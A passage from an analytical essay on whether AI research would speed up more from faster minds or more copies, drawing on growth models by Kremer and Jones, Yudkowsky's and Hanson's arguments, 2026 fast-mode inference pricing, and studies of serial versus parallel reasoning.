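He considered whether technology had accelerated by itself, with population following. If population had contributed nothing, φ would have to be about 4 to fit the same history. Technology doubled after the Second World War, and with φ at 4, that doubling would have made it grow eight times as fast, which did not happen.

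### Growth that fades

Recent history is also a problem for the simplest version of Kremer's model. World population rose by 77% between 1960 and 1990, so technology should have been improving about 77% faster in 1990 than in 1960. But productivity growth was constant or falling in the postwar decades. Jones (1995) argued in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* that many growth models of the time had this fault. He proposed a modified version in which long-run growth depends on the population's growth rate rather than its size.

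The change amounts to setting φ below 1. Dividing the research equation by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate = δ · N^λ / A^(1−φ)

With φ below 1, the bottom of the fraction rises as technology improves. A constant number of researchers therefore produces slower and slower growth. For growth to stay constant, N^λ has to rise as fast as A^(1−φ). If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, this happens when

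growth rate = λn / (1−φ)

Suppose λ and φ are both 0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 2% a year. In the long run, technology also grows by 2% a year. If the number of researchers suddenly doubles and then keeps growing at 2%, technology's growth rate jumps to 2.8%. If the researchers and everything they wait for become twice as fast instead, it jumps to 4%.

Both gains fade, and the growth rate eventually returns to 2%. Yudkowsky was right that in this family of models, doubling the population does not permanently halve the doubling time, but neither does doubling everyone's speed.

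The boost to growth fades slowly. After 40 years, technology is still growing by about 2.5% a year with the extra researchers and about 3% with the extra speed. The gain in the level of technology is permanent. The extra researchers eventually make that level twice as high as it would have been, and the extra speed four times as high.

There is some evidence that a long temporary boost can look like normal growth. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, attributed 80% of recent US growth to rising education and rising research intensity. Neither can rise forever, so on this account we can infer little about the long-run growth rate from even a long, steady record of growth.

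*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* gives a similar result for machines that take over part of research while people remain essential for the rest. If φ is below 1, a single step of automation raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. If machines take over some of the remaining tasks every year, long-run growth rises, because the same people can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

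Speed would also raise long-run growth if it kept increasing. If everything in research speeds up by s a year, the long-run growth rate becomes (λn + s)/(1−φ). In the example above, a 2% annual increase in speed adds four percentage points to growth, while a 2% annual increase in the number of researchers adds only two. The formula takes both rates as given, so it does not cover cases where research results themselves enlarge the research workforce.

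Some economists prefer another kind of model, in which a larger population makes a larger variety of products and spreads its research over all of them. The amount of research on each product stays the same, so a larger population does not speed up growth. In such a model with φ equal to 1, researchers who worked twice as fast on the same products would still permanently double the growth rate, so Yudkowsky's distinction between more researchers and faster ones would matter even more than his argument requires.

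In the families of models that follow Kremer and Jones, however, his claim does not imply his conclusion. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers has the same effect as doubling their speed. If φ is also 1, either change permanently halves the doubling time, and if φ is below 1, either gives the same temporary boost. The choice between copies and speed matters for research when λ differs from 1, whether or not the boost lasts.

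### What the growth record reveals about λ and φ

Kremer's own estimate of λ counts against Yudkowsky's view. In a more general version of his model, Kremer combined the fact that population growth had been roughly proportional to population for most of history with modern growth rates, which he took to be 2% a year for productivity and 1% for population. This gave him a φ of 0.4 and a λ of 1.2.

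When λ is 1.2, the 10,000 researchers produce about 63,000 units in one year, more than the about 25,000 that the hundred researchers produce in a century.

That figure can't be applied directly to laboratories, though, because Kremer's N is the whole population. A larger population also means larger markets, which give inventors more to gain, and over time a growing share of people have had the education to do research. An exponent on population includes both effects. The result is also sensitive to the modern figures. If productivity had grown by 1% a year instead of 2%, the same calculation would give a λ of 1.5 and a φ of −0.5.

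Data on actual researchers are less encouraging. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with its results across industries, products and firms, and found that effort was rising substantially while research productivity fell sharply. In their best-known example, Moore's Law, doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

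Such a fall could come from a low λ, a φ below 1, or both, and we can't tell which from a smooth record of growth. For a rough calculation, suppose chip density doubled 20 times at a steady pace while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. In the research equation, 1−φ must then be about 0.21 times λ, so φ is about 0.79 if λ is 1 and about 0.90 if λ is 0.5. Both pairs fit the chip record equally well, but they have different implications for a chip company choosing between ten times as many researchers and researchers who are ten times as fast. The two options are equally good if λ is 1, but the faster researchers achieve about three times as much if λ is 0.5.

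To tell the pairs apart, an economist would need cases in which the number of researchers jumped while technology hardly changed. Such cases are rare when growth has been steady for decades.

In this calculation φ is positive, even though the paper's title suggests that ideas are getting harder to find. These are compatible because Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity by percentage growth. If each researcher added the same absolute amount to technology every year, that amount would be a shrinking percentage of the total, and measured productivity would fall. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on their work, questions why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. This objection applies more to the word "harder" than to the forecast, because keeping technology doubling at the same pace would still require the extra researchers.

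It is also uncertain whether values measured on humans apply to AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* gives two reasons why φ might be low. One is that new researchers have more to learn before they can contribute. An AI that could absorb much more of existing knowledge might avoid this problem. The other is that people have already made the easy discoveries. The chapter compares this to fishing out a pond, where better fishermen would still face the same shortage of fish.

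### Discoveries that need earlier discoveries

The research equation does not explain why λ might be low. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) gave a reason that would favour speed. He described the economic resource of time as the ability of events to happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, or the transistor before somebody else had discovered electricity.

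His commercial example was Intel, which had not doubled its research staff to produce new generations of chips twice as often. He inferred that Intel expected its largest gains to come from discoveries it could make only after its current ones. Intel was spending about 17% of its sales on research, so doubling the staff would have been difficult but possible.

The inference is weaker than it looks. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, pointed out that Intel might also be waiting for discoveries made elsewhere. The company may have judged that faster progress would not cover the extra salaries. And the 18-fold increase that Bloom and colleagues found suggests that chip makers did value having more researchers, since they kept hiring them to maintain the pace.

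Yudkowsky also compared how many consecutive steps brains and computers can take. A neuron fires at most about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second can involve only about a hundred steps in a row, however many neurons work side by side. Over a day, that comes to fewer than ten million steps. A processor of 2013 could perform about 100 trillion operations one after another in a day. As he noted, though, each processor operation is very simple, so the comparison doesn't show how much faster an AI would think.

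His broadest evidence was his impression that the world had not changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite a vast increase in the number of scientists. He admitted that he knew most scientific fields only from a great distance. He offered several explanations, which have very different consequences for AI.

Problems may have become harder about as fast as fields added scientists. In the research equation, φ represents this effect, which gives faster researchers no advantage over more researchers. Or so much of science may have to be done in sequence that additional scientists have little to do once the best people are working on the most important problems. This effect, represented by λ, would hold back AI copies as much as human scientists.

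Yudkowsky thought it more plausible that human institutions waste most of the additional talent. Established scientists may resist new ideas until they retire. Funding bodies may be unable to tell who is good at research, and an organisation may have room for only a few people's ideas. He thought these problems need not affect other kinds of minds, especially a single AI that expands onto more hardware.

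If he was right about that, his case for faster minds over more minds is weaker, because AI copies that could pool their results without rivalry or bureaucracy might have a λ much closer to 1 than human scientists do. But identical copies might all try the same approach, which would lower λ.

Even well-coordinated copies would eventually run out of useful work. Suppose a field has 50 promising experiments to try, and nobody can choose the next 50 until the results are in. Going from 5 copies to 50 helps a lot, but going from 50 to 5,000 helps very little. A single λ that fits the numbers of researchers seen so far could therefore be much too high for millions of copies.

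### Laboratories at night

All this assumes that faster researchers never have to wait for anything slower than themselves. Yudkowsky argued that waiting is not the main constraint in most fields, because most laboratories close overnight so that their researchers can sleep. If instruments were the main constraint, laboratories would run night shifts. Observatories and particle accelerators, where instruments are scarce, schedule every minute of instrument time.

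The argument shows that most instruments are not scarce enough to be worth using around the clock, but much of the work may still consist of waiting. Cells keep growing in an incubator after everyone has gone home, and a patient in a drug trial takes just as long to recover whether or not the laboratory is open. An experiment can therefore set the pace of the whole project even if the laboratory is empty at night.

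Fields also differ greatly in what they would gain from faster thinking. Yudkowsky gave mathematics as a field limited almost entirely by how fast people think. He put astronomy at the other extreme, because astronomers who thought twice as fast would still be limited by telescope time. He saw no obvious way for faster physicists to speed up high-energy physics, though smarter ones might learn more from the data they already had.

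Suppose a project takes two years, one of thinking and one of waiting for results. If the researchers think ten times as fast, the project takes 1.1 years, which is 1.8 times as fast. If they think a hundred times as fast, the project is 1.98 times as fast. Even if thinking took no time, the project would still take a year, so its pace would only double. Faster thinking alone could make research a thousand times as fast only if waiting took up less than a thousandth of the original time.

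In such a field, more researchers can be better than faster ones even if λ is low. Ten times as many researchers, with ten times as much equipment, produce 3.2 times as much when λ is 0.5. Researchers who think ten times as fast produce only 1.8 times as much if half of the original project was spent waiting. For small changes, and ignoring cost, speed is better only if the share of time spent thinking is greater than λ. But the extra researchers do need the extra equipment. Ten times as many astronomers sharing one telescope will be no better off than faster ones.

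The waiting itself might get shorter. Yudkowsky pointed out that there has been little reason to build very fast laboratory equipment while slow human brains have to operate it. Once thinking is fast, the same money would earn more if spent on instruments. But he added that building new instruments takes much longer than rewriting a program, so the need for them could slow down an AI that was otherwise improving very quickly.

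He suspected that a very capable AI could find a way around this by extracting more from existing data. He suggested that if it could work out the shapes of proteins by thought alone, it might soon be able to build machines at the scale of molecules. AI systems have since become very good at predicting protein structures, but molecular machines of that kind have not followed. This isn't a full test, because he was imagining a superintelligence that would make use of the predictions. But even this success depended on decades of waiting, because the systems learned from structures that laboratories had measured over that time.

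The bottleneck argument from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* also applies to research. Computers perform arithmetic about 100 billion times as fast as they did during the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. Some other essential processes face physical limits, such as the maximum efficiency of a power plant. Arithmetic is much narrower than thinking, so the comparison does not rule out a large effect from faster researchers.

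At seventeen, Yudkowsky used to ask what would happen when computers that doubled in speed every eighteen months were doing the research. By 2013 he thought faster hardware was unlikely to be a key continuing factor in an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing progress by AI that improves AI. The speed at which processors take consecutive steps had barely increased since 2004, and new chip factories take a long time to build. He expected an AI to gain more from better algorithms and from spreading onto existing hardware. He still thought extremely fast thinking would probably arrive at some point, partly because better algorithms could let an AI reach the same thought in fewer consecutive steps.

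## What speed costs and what it buys

Hanson's growth model has no separate variable for how fast its machine workers think. His later book, *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016), describes a society of emulations, or "ems", most of which think far faster than people. Employers buy speed much as they buy office space, so how fast an em runs depends on what extra speed costs and what it is worth to the employer.

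### What a faster em would cost

Neurons are so much slower than electronics that one processor can simulate many of them in turn and still keep up with the brain. An em's owner can make it think twice as fast by spreading the same neurons over twice as many processors, which doubles the cost of running it.

Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to about a million times human speed. Above that range, each further 1% of speed would add more than 1% to the cost, up to a maximum of perhaps a billion times human speed. Very slow ems would cost more than in proportion to their speed, because they still need storage for the whole mind, however rarely it runs.

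Where the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, a given amount of thinking costs the same at every speed, so Hanson's growth model could leave speed out. Even a small practical advantage is then enough to determine how fast an em should run, so his estimate of typical speeds depends almost entirely on demand.

### Who would pay for it

Some of the demand for speed comes from races to finish first. Hanson expects the em economy to double every few weeks, so it would double many times during a project that took two years at human speed. At a thousand times human speed, the project would take about 18 hours if only thinking took time. A 40-year career at that speed would last about two weeks, whereas a much slower em would see its job change before its career was over.

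A faster em also wears out in less calendar time. Hanson thinks that minds become inflexible with experience and can no longer compete after a few centuries of subjective time. An em running at a thousand times human speed lives through two centuries in 73 days, after which its employer needs a younger copy.

Another reason to pay for speed is that it reduces the need for coordination. If two tasks depend closely on each other, an employer can hire two ems who coordinate or one em at double speed who does both. The single em loses time switching between tasks and probably has less suitable skills for at least one of them, but it doesn't have to explain its work to a colleague. Hanson thinks the single fast em would often be the better choice in design and management. One very fast em might write all the parts of an intricate program. Managers would run faster than their staff so that each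 could supervise more of them, and he imagines some firms with one very fast boss.

In a negotiation, the faster side can think through more replies. The other side loses much of what the faster side gains, so competition for this advantage could push speeds up without adding much to output.

An em's speed also has to suit the size of its body, because small limbs swing faster than large ones and the mind must react quickly enough to control them. Hanson shrinks the body in proportion to the mind's speedup, so an em running at a thousand times human speed suits a body a millimetre or two tall. An employer might also run an em faster during sleep and leisure than during work, so that it returns to work almost at once.

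But the speed of light limits how far apart fast ems can be and still interact easily. A signal takes about 100 microseconds to travel 15 kilometres and back. To an em running at a thousand times human speed, this feels like a tenth of a second, close to a human reaction time. Hanson gives 15 kilometres as the greatest distance at which such ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality. At a million times human speed, the same calculation gives 15 metres.

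Ems also need to talk to minds that run at other speeds. An em that deals with humans all day has to run at roughly human speed. For an occasional meeting, the slower em can move to faster hardware, but colleagues who talk constantly do better to run at the same speed all the time. Hanson therefore expects speeds to cluster. Once many ems in a trade run at one speed, a newcomer gains by adopting it, even if a slightly different speed would suit the task better. He puts neighbouring clusters about a factor of eight apart, for example at 125, 1,000 and 8,000 times human speed.

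He estimates that the most common speed is about a thousand times human speed, with a range of 250 to 4,000. According to *Variations*, a later chapter of the book, the first ems run near human speed, and most move to the faster common speed early on. Typical speeds may later fall because cities grow and signals take longer to cross them. The estimate therefore seems to depend more on the size of cities than on the limits of computing.

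A thousandfold speedup is far from the human-speed workers that Yudkowsky complained about in 2008, but Hanson maintains that faster ems should not make the economy grow much faster. He attributes the em economy's rapid growth to stronger competition, the greater importance of computers and, above all, factories that can make workers as quickly as they make other equipment. He also expects innovation to matter less to ems than to us. This matters to his conclusion because research is where faster minds could most plausibly do something that more minds could not.

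### Does speed cost more than its share?

The assumption that an em's cost is proportional to its speed may not hold for real hardware. A processor uses more energy per operation at a higher clock rate, so people who want to save electricity often run theirs below the maximum. If an em running at a thousand times the ordinary speed needed chips with a thousand times the clock rate, it would cost far more than a thousand ordinary ems.

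Hanson's ems avoid this by using more processors rather than faster ones, but those processors have to communicate. In the worst case, each needs the state of the whole brain at every step. Doubling the speed then takes twice as many processors, each receiving that state twice as often, so the traffic between them quadruples, and running ten times as fast multiplies it by 100.

The real penalty could be much smaller. Signals in the brain travel at only tens of metres per second, so a processor that simulates a small cube of tissue may need data only from the six cubes around it. Cutting the brain into twice as many cubes increases their total surface by 26%. If signals also cross that surface at twice the rate, traffic rises about 2.5-fold, which is not much more than proportional. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how brains work and how much detail an emulation has to reproduce,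 and nobody knows either yet.

Parallel work has its own inefficiencies, though, because some steps have to wait for others. If a tenth of a project has to be done in sequence, adding workers can't make it more than ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

Suppose the other nine tenths of that project can be split perfectly. Ten ordinary ems finish in 19% of the time that one would need, and a single em at ten times normal speed finishes in 10%. If the ten keep their hardware throughout, they use 1.9 times as much of it as the job requires. The fast em is then cheaper if the surcharge on its thinking is less than 90%. If half the project is sequential, the fast em is cheaper up to a surcharge of 450%. These margins shrink if the ten can rent out their hardware while they wait, and the buyer then has to decide only how much finishing sooner is worth. So some employers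 would still buy speed even if its price rose more than proportionally.

### Serving one user or a hundred

Nobody can test these arguments on an em, but language models provide a partial test. They write text one token at a time, each a word or piece of a word. A model must process the text so far to produce the next token, so it cannot produce the hundredth before the ninety-ninth. Models trained to reason write out their intermediate thoughts in the same way before they answer, so a longer train of thought means a longer wait.

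At each step, the chips have to fetch from memory the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers it learned in training. With only one user, the chips spend most of their time fetching rather than calculating. If a hundred users are waiting for their next token, the chips can fetch the weights once and use them for everybody, which operators call batching.

An invented example shows what it does to costs. Suppose that fetching the weights takes 10 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes another 0.1 milliseconds per user:

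| Users in the batch | Time per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 ms | 50 | 5,000 |
| 25 | 12.5 ms | 80 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 10.1 ms | 99 | 99 |

Cutting the batch from 100 users to 25 makes the model 1.6 times as fast for each user and every token 2.5 times as expensive. A single user with the chips to themselves gets barely twice the original speed at about fifty times the cost per token. To go faster, the operator has to split the model's weights across more chips or buy chips with faster memory. Real systems are more complicated, partly because each user's text also takes up memory, but the trade-off is similar. This trade-off looks more like the steep end of Hanson's cost curve than its long proportional stretch.

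Batching also favours many copies over faster ones, though this may not apply to ems. All the copies of a language model use the same weights, so running them together lowers the cost of each. Two copies of an em start out identical but then form different memories, and if those memories change the connections in their brains, the hardware has to store and fetch each brain separately.

### The price of speed in 2026

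Current models already produce words much faster than people speak. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens per second on its maximum effort setting. That is around 40 words per second, while people speak at two or three. This comparison overstates the model's speed advantage, because the model may write thousands of tokens to reach a conclusion that a person reaches without putting anything into words.

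Several providers now sell the same model at more than one speed. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Fast mode*, the same model can produce up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second with no change in capability. Vercel, a reseller, says on its page *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)* that this mode "allocates more compute per request", which is consistent with smaller batches but also with other methods.

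The surcharge has varied a great deal. When Anthropic launched the mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it charged six times the standard rate, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported. By late 2026 it charged double for newer models. The standard prices for Opus 5.5 come from Anthropic's *Pricing* and both prices for Fable 5.2 from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*:

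| Model | Standard price per million output tokens | Fast price | Fast price ÷ standard price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, at launch | $25 | $150 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | $40 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $80 | 2 |

If the hourly cost of running a model rose only in proportion to its speed, each token would cost the same at any speed, and the last column would show 1 in every row.

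If a copy of Fable 5.2 writes 50 tokens per second without a break, it produces 180,000 tokens an hour, which cost $7.20. A second copy adds another $7.20. If fast mode instead doubles the first copy's speed, that copy produces 360,000 tokens an hour at twice the price per token, for a total of $28.80. Doubling the speed therefore adds $21.60 an hour, three times as much as a second copy. At the launch prices for Opus 4.6, it would have added eleven times as much as a second copy. If fast mode reaches the full 2.5 times normal speed, Fable costs $36 an hour, compared with $18 for the same number of tokens from ordinary copies.

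A fixed job of a million tokens costs $40 at standard speed. Two copies that split the work perfectly still cost $40 in total and finish in half the time. Fast mode costs $80 and finishes in as little as 40% of the time. The second copy may have to read the same background material, but this adds little to the cost because input to Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens when it is new and $0.20 when it is stored from an earlier request.

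OpenAI's prices cover a wider range. A million output tokens from GPT-6 Astra cost $25 through the Batch service, which is for work that can wait, and $50 at the standard rate. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists the Fast service at $100, and the OpenAI price list has Ultrafast at $300. An output token from the same model therefore costs twelve times as much through Ultrafast as through Batch.

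OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced in August that GPT-5.6 Sol could run up to 14 times as fast as standard, at up to 750 tokens per second. The speed came from Cerebras chips, which have very fast on-chip memory, as one would expect from the batching argument. The announcement gave no price for Sol. The sixfold Ultrafast price is for Astra, a different model, so it can't be combined with Sol's speedup to work out what speed costs.

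Prices are only a rough guide to costs. For its GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI charges three times the standard rate for Ultrafast until the end of February 2027 and six times from the next day, though the hardware is unlikely to double in cost overnight. Both that jump and the fall in Anthropic's surcharge suggest that prices depend a good deal on scarce capacity and customers' willingness to pay. For now, copies are clearly the cheaper way to buy more thinking, but paying double for speed is a small expense compared with what speed could be worth in a race. No one yet sells models that run at a hundred or a thousand times today's standard speed, so we can't tell from market prices whether Hanson's proportional costs would hold there.

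The faster modes speed up only the writing of tokens. Anthropic notes that its fast mode is not designed to shorten the wait for the first token. It also can't make other software run faster. If an AI programmer spends half its time waiting for tests to finish, writing 2.5 times as fast shortens the whole job by only 30%, for twice the price.

Providers recommend paying for speed mainly when a person is waiting or events are still unfolding. A second Anthropic guide called *Fast mode*, for the programming tool Claude Code, suggests using the faster setting for live debugging and tight deadlines, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks. OpenAI's examples are system outages, suspicious transactions and conversations with customers. OpenAI also expects its researchers to run several rounds of experiments in a working day instead of one batch overnight, though it has not reported how much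 faster their research goes. These uses resemble Hanson's races and his ems who have to keep pace with someone else, but they hardly include the close coordination between AI workers that matters so much in his account.

### One long line of thought or several short ones

A buyer choosing between speed and copies needs to know how far a problem can be divided. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) approach this question through the theory of computation in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, using Sudoku as an example. A solver can fill in many squares of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each square depends on others, so the solver has to follow a long chain of deductions. Many easy puzzles may take as much total work as a single hard one, but extra processors speed up only the easy puzzles.

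Formally, a problem counts as parallel if, with a reasonable number of processors, the number of consecutive steps grows very slowly as the problem gets larger, roughly like a power of the logarithm of its size. For example, half a million processors can add up a million numbers in 20 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. A problem is inherently serial if no such method exists. A computer can get around this if the number of processors grows exponentially with the problem's size, but that soon becomes impossible in practice.

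Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that some efficiently solvable problems are inherently serial. Liu and colleagues argue that these include some kinds of sequential decision and predicting the motion of many colliding objects. A collision changes where the objects go next, so a simulation has to work out one collision before those that follow. They also hypothesize that mathematical question answering is inherently serial.

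The theory also helps explain why written reasoning improves language models. A model has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass allows only a fixed number of consecutive steps, however large the problem. When the model writes a token and reads it back, it gets another pass that can use the last result. Making the model wider doesn't add consecutive steps. Liu and colleagues therefore call for faster sequential hardware as well as more parallel hardware, and name Cerebras as an example.

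These results confirm Yudkowsky's point about the nine women and the baby for some problems, but they don't show how common those problems are. They apply to the hardest cases of each kind of problem. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may solve most cases that come up in practice, or get close enough to the answer.

Mahankali, Wen and Ma (2026), in *Divide-and-Conquer CoT*, tested how much of its work a real model could split up. They trained DeepScaleR, a small model that had learned to solve mathematics problems with long reasoning, to act as both director and worker. The director starts on the problem, looks for parts that do not depend on each other, and hands them to three workers, which are copies of the same model. Each worker sees the director's notes but not the other workers' reasoning. When all three have finished, the director reads their work and either answers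 or assigns more tasks.

The researchers first showed the model 3,411 examples of reasoning that another AI had rearranged into this form, and its accuracy fell sharply. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and penalised long waits, until accuracy recovered. They did not measure the wait in seconds. As a proxy, they counted the tokens on the longest path, which is everything the director writes plus the longest contribution from a worker in each round.

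The results on two of the six tests, AIME (a competition for strong school mathematicians) and Minerva Math (a collection of technical problems), show both the promise and the limits.

| Method | AIME 2024 accuracy | Longest path | Minerva Math accuracy | Longest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.20% | 9,540 | 36.65% | 4,879 |
| Original model, trained to be brief | 39.03% | 6,023 | 37.36% | 3,122 |
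| Director and workers | 41.87% | 5,974 | 35.16% | 2,865 |
| Director and workers, trained to be brief | 40.85% | 4,740 | 35.02% | 2,454 |

On AIME, the director and workers were slightly more accurate than the original model, and their longest path was 37% shorter. Across all six tests, the path was 35% to 41% shorter. Much of this reduction came from writing fewer tokens in total. The director and workers together wrote just under 1.2 times as many tokens as were on the longest path. On AIME, that total was roughly 7,000 tokens, compared with 9,540 for the original model. If three workers had shared all the reasoning equally, the total would have been 3 times the longest path.

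The fairest comparison is between the two versions that Mahankali and colleagues trained to be brief. Here, splitting the work shortened the longest path by about 20% on every test. Accuracy changed little except on Minerva Math, where it fell by 2.3 points. The researchers suspect that those problems require several calculations in a row. The model also did more sequential thinking late in its main training, after they had removed the problems it always got right and accuracy began to matter more. These results come from one small model working on mathematics, and a model better at directing the work might find more of it to divide.

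A cruder way to use copies is to have each one attempt the whole problem and then take a vote. With three attempts, voting raised the original model's accuracy on AIME from 39.4% to 44.2% under the same token limit. Unlike the arrangement with a director and workers, voting did not save time, because it had to wait for the slowest attempt.

Longer reasoning does not always help. *Why 'Thinking More' Isn't Always Making Generative AI Smarter*, a July 2025 article from the University of Maryland, describes experiments in which researchers used words such as "wait" to prompt models to keep thinking. Accuracy improved at first, then fell as the answers became more erratic. Running several independent lines of reasoning was up to 20% more accurate than extending one.

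This counts against very long trains of thought, but not necessarily against speed. A model that runs ten times as fast can make ten attempts in a row, starting fresh each time, instead of thinking ten times as long about one. It would finish at the same time as ten ordinary copies working in parallel, although the copies are cheaper at current prices.

Work splits well if someone can list all the parts before any of them is finished. Examples include checking separate cases of a proof, reading a thousand log files and trying several approaches to the same problem. Long calculations, detailed simulations and much debugging split poorly because each result determines what to do next. Many jobs are a mixture, and someone has to identify which parts are independent. Mahankali and colleagues had to guard against mistakes in this step, so they asked the AI that prepared their examples to justify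 each division, so that no worker would need another's answer.

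## Whether more minds can replace smarter ones

Splitting a job among copies helps only if at least one of them can do each part. Economic models that measure labour in standard units assume this condition is met, because they treat enough ordinary workers as equal to one exceptional worker. Yudkowsky argued, starting with the example of chimpanzees, that this assumption was a worse mistake than leaving out speed.

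### Four chimpanzees and one human

In December 2008, Yudkowsky pointed out that a chimpanzee's brain has about a quarter of the volume of a human's, but that four chimpanzees do not equal one human. His full argument goes roughly like this:

1. More minds of one kind do not add up to a mind of a better kind. No number of chimpanzees will work out algebra.
2. The change that separates the two kinds was modest. A human brain is only about four times as large, and a better design accounts for the rest.
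3. Human minds are probably nowhere near the best possible, so further changes could produce minds as far above ours as ours are above a chimpanzee's.
4. A model that holds ability at the human level therefore leaves out the largest effect of advanced AI.

The first premise is hard to deny, but a chimpanzee brain enlarged fourfold would probably not be a human brain either. Yudkowsky made this point himself in 2013. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if size had been enough, our ancestors would have become human much sooner. He concluded that most of the difference lies in how the brain works. So the comparison favours better designs over more minds, but it gives little support to bigger minds of the same design.

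He did find some evidence that larger brains were worth having. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. In a species that has reached a rough balance, a little more energy should help about equally wherever the body spends it, because otherwise natural selection would shift energy to the more useful organ. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking were worth little, the brain should shrink. Our ancestors' brains instead grew about fourfold, so better designs must have made extra brain tissue more valuable.

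Yudkowsky admitted that we can infer very little from this about how large the gains were. Brain growth shows that thinking helped our ancestors leave descendants, which is a poor measure of how well they thought. John von Neumann, his example of extreme intelligence, had only one child. Difficult births may have kept heads small, but Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, so recent selection for larger brains does not seem to have been strong. Among living people, brain size correlates with IQ at about 0.3, and childhood nutrition could explain part of that. His firmest conclusion is that the path from ape to human did not take a hundredfold increase in hardware, which is evidence against the view that every step in intelligence needs exponentially more computing power.

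In 2008, he argued for the third premise that if some smaller change to a chimpanzee had been enough to produce a technological civilisation, that civilisation would have come before ours. Humans are therefore probably close to the least intelligent creatures that can build one. This is a good reason to expect that minds can be smarter than ours, but it doesn't show how much smarter they can be or what the extra intelligence would be worth.

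In 2013 Yudkowsky gave further signs that the human brain is poorly designed. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and they program computers with brains that evolved for making bows and arrows. But the multiplication example also gives some reason to doubt that fixing such flaws would speed up economic growth, since growth did not speed up when computers took over arithmetic.

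### Gains that come only once

The last step of the argument assumes that the next improvement in minds will bring as large a gain as the one that made us human. Yudkowsky himself gave the best reason to doubt this.

People have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees haven't, but no single human brain could have managed it. There are many more humans than chimpanzees, and humans can talk and write, so their knowledge builds up over generations. The part of our advantage that comes from numbers and writing can't also be credited to better brains. A species also learns to accumulate knowledge only once, so if most of our advantage came from that, a mind with a better brain than ours would not make the same leap again.

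Yudkowsky illustrated this with minds that differ in how much of their learning they can pass on. A thousand minds that pass on 1% might outdo a hundred million that pass on nothing. But a thousand minds that pass on everything might still do worse than a hundred million that pass on 1%, because going from nothing to 1% brings most of the benefit.

A similar argument applies to abstract thought. Humans can handle concepts that chimpanzees cannot represent, such as the number thirty-seven. Perhaps a mind capable of this much abstraction can think about anything. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* includes a fictional theorem to that effect and is set in a future with fast human-level minds but no superintelligent ones.

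Yudkowsky replied that language and individual ability depend on each other. Chimpanzees with a perfect way of passing on skills would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. Humans may be only just over the threshold. Humans can't copy a skill from one head to another, whereas AIs might run as thousands of Einsteins who share their thoughts.

He found the argument from abstract thought much weaker, since many people have tried and failed to learn linear algebra. With enough paper and patience, such a person could calculate by hand everything von Neumann's brain would do and still not understand the subject. Yudkowsky was willing to believe that our ancestors had crossed important thresholds, but not that such a young species had already crossed them all. He conceded that growth records can hardly settle the matter, and that people seem able to grasp every future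 technology they can now imagine. The second concession may not mean much, because nobody can list technologies that people cannot imagine.

Yudkowsky's answer about communication supports Hanson's position more than his own. Thousands of Einsteins who share their thoughts would still be many minds of human ability. If they would achieve great things, a model with many copies and good communication already includes a very large effect. To show that the model's main omission is greater ability, Yudkowsky needs gains that even these Einsteins could not achieve. His point about linear algebra suggests that such gains may exist, but not that they would be larger than what the Einsteins could achieve.

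Hanson also sees intelligence differently. He thinks of it more as a bundle of many separate improvements, most of them small, than as one quantity that a better design could raise all at once. This fits his 2008 reply that economists can treat the parts of a mind like any other product that improves.

The chimpanzee comparison is a difficulty for this view, because our ancestors became better at a very wide range of things after fairly modest changes to their brains. Hanson could answer that culture supplied most of these abilities later, which returns the argument to the question of one-time gains.

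Even if Hanson is right, more minds can't always replace better ones. If ten workers all lack the same skill, adding a hundred more like them won't supply it. A large group helps when its members lack different skills, as in a hospital where surgeons and pharmacists each do work the other can't, but copies of one AI model all start out lacking the same skills.

### Kasparov against the World

In 1999, Garry Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against a team called the World. More than 50,000 people took part at least once. About 5,000 voted on a typical move, and the team played whichever move won the vote. Four young chess stars coordinated the team and a fifth master advised it. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into anything.

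Yudkowsky used the game to compare one excellent mind with many lesser ones. The voters on each move together had thousands of times as much brain tissue as Kasparov and still lost. But the World played far better than its strongest individual members could have done alone, so combining many players did add a good deal of ability.

Yudkowsky gave several reasons for caution. Most of the voters were too weak to contribute much, so Kasparov was not facing 5,000 masters. The players could also share ideas only in words. Nobody could analyse a position deeply and then copy that state of mind to a hundred others to explore different continuations. A team of AIs might be able to do this, and might also copy its best player's skill to everyone else. In a later footnote, Yudkowsky added that Kasparov had apparently been reading the World's discussion forum during the game, while his own thoughts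 stayed private. He thought this substantially weakened the evidence.

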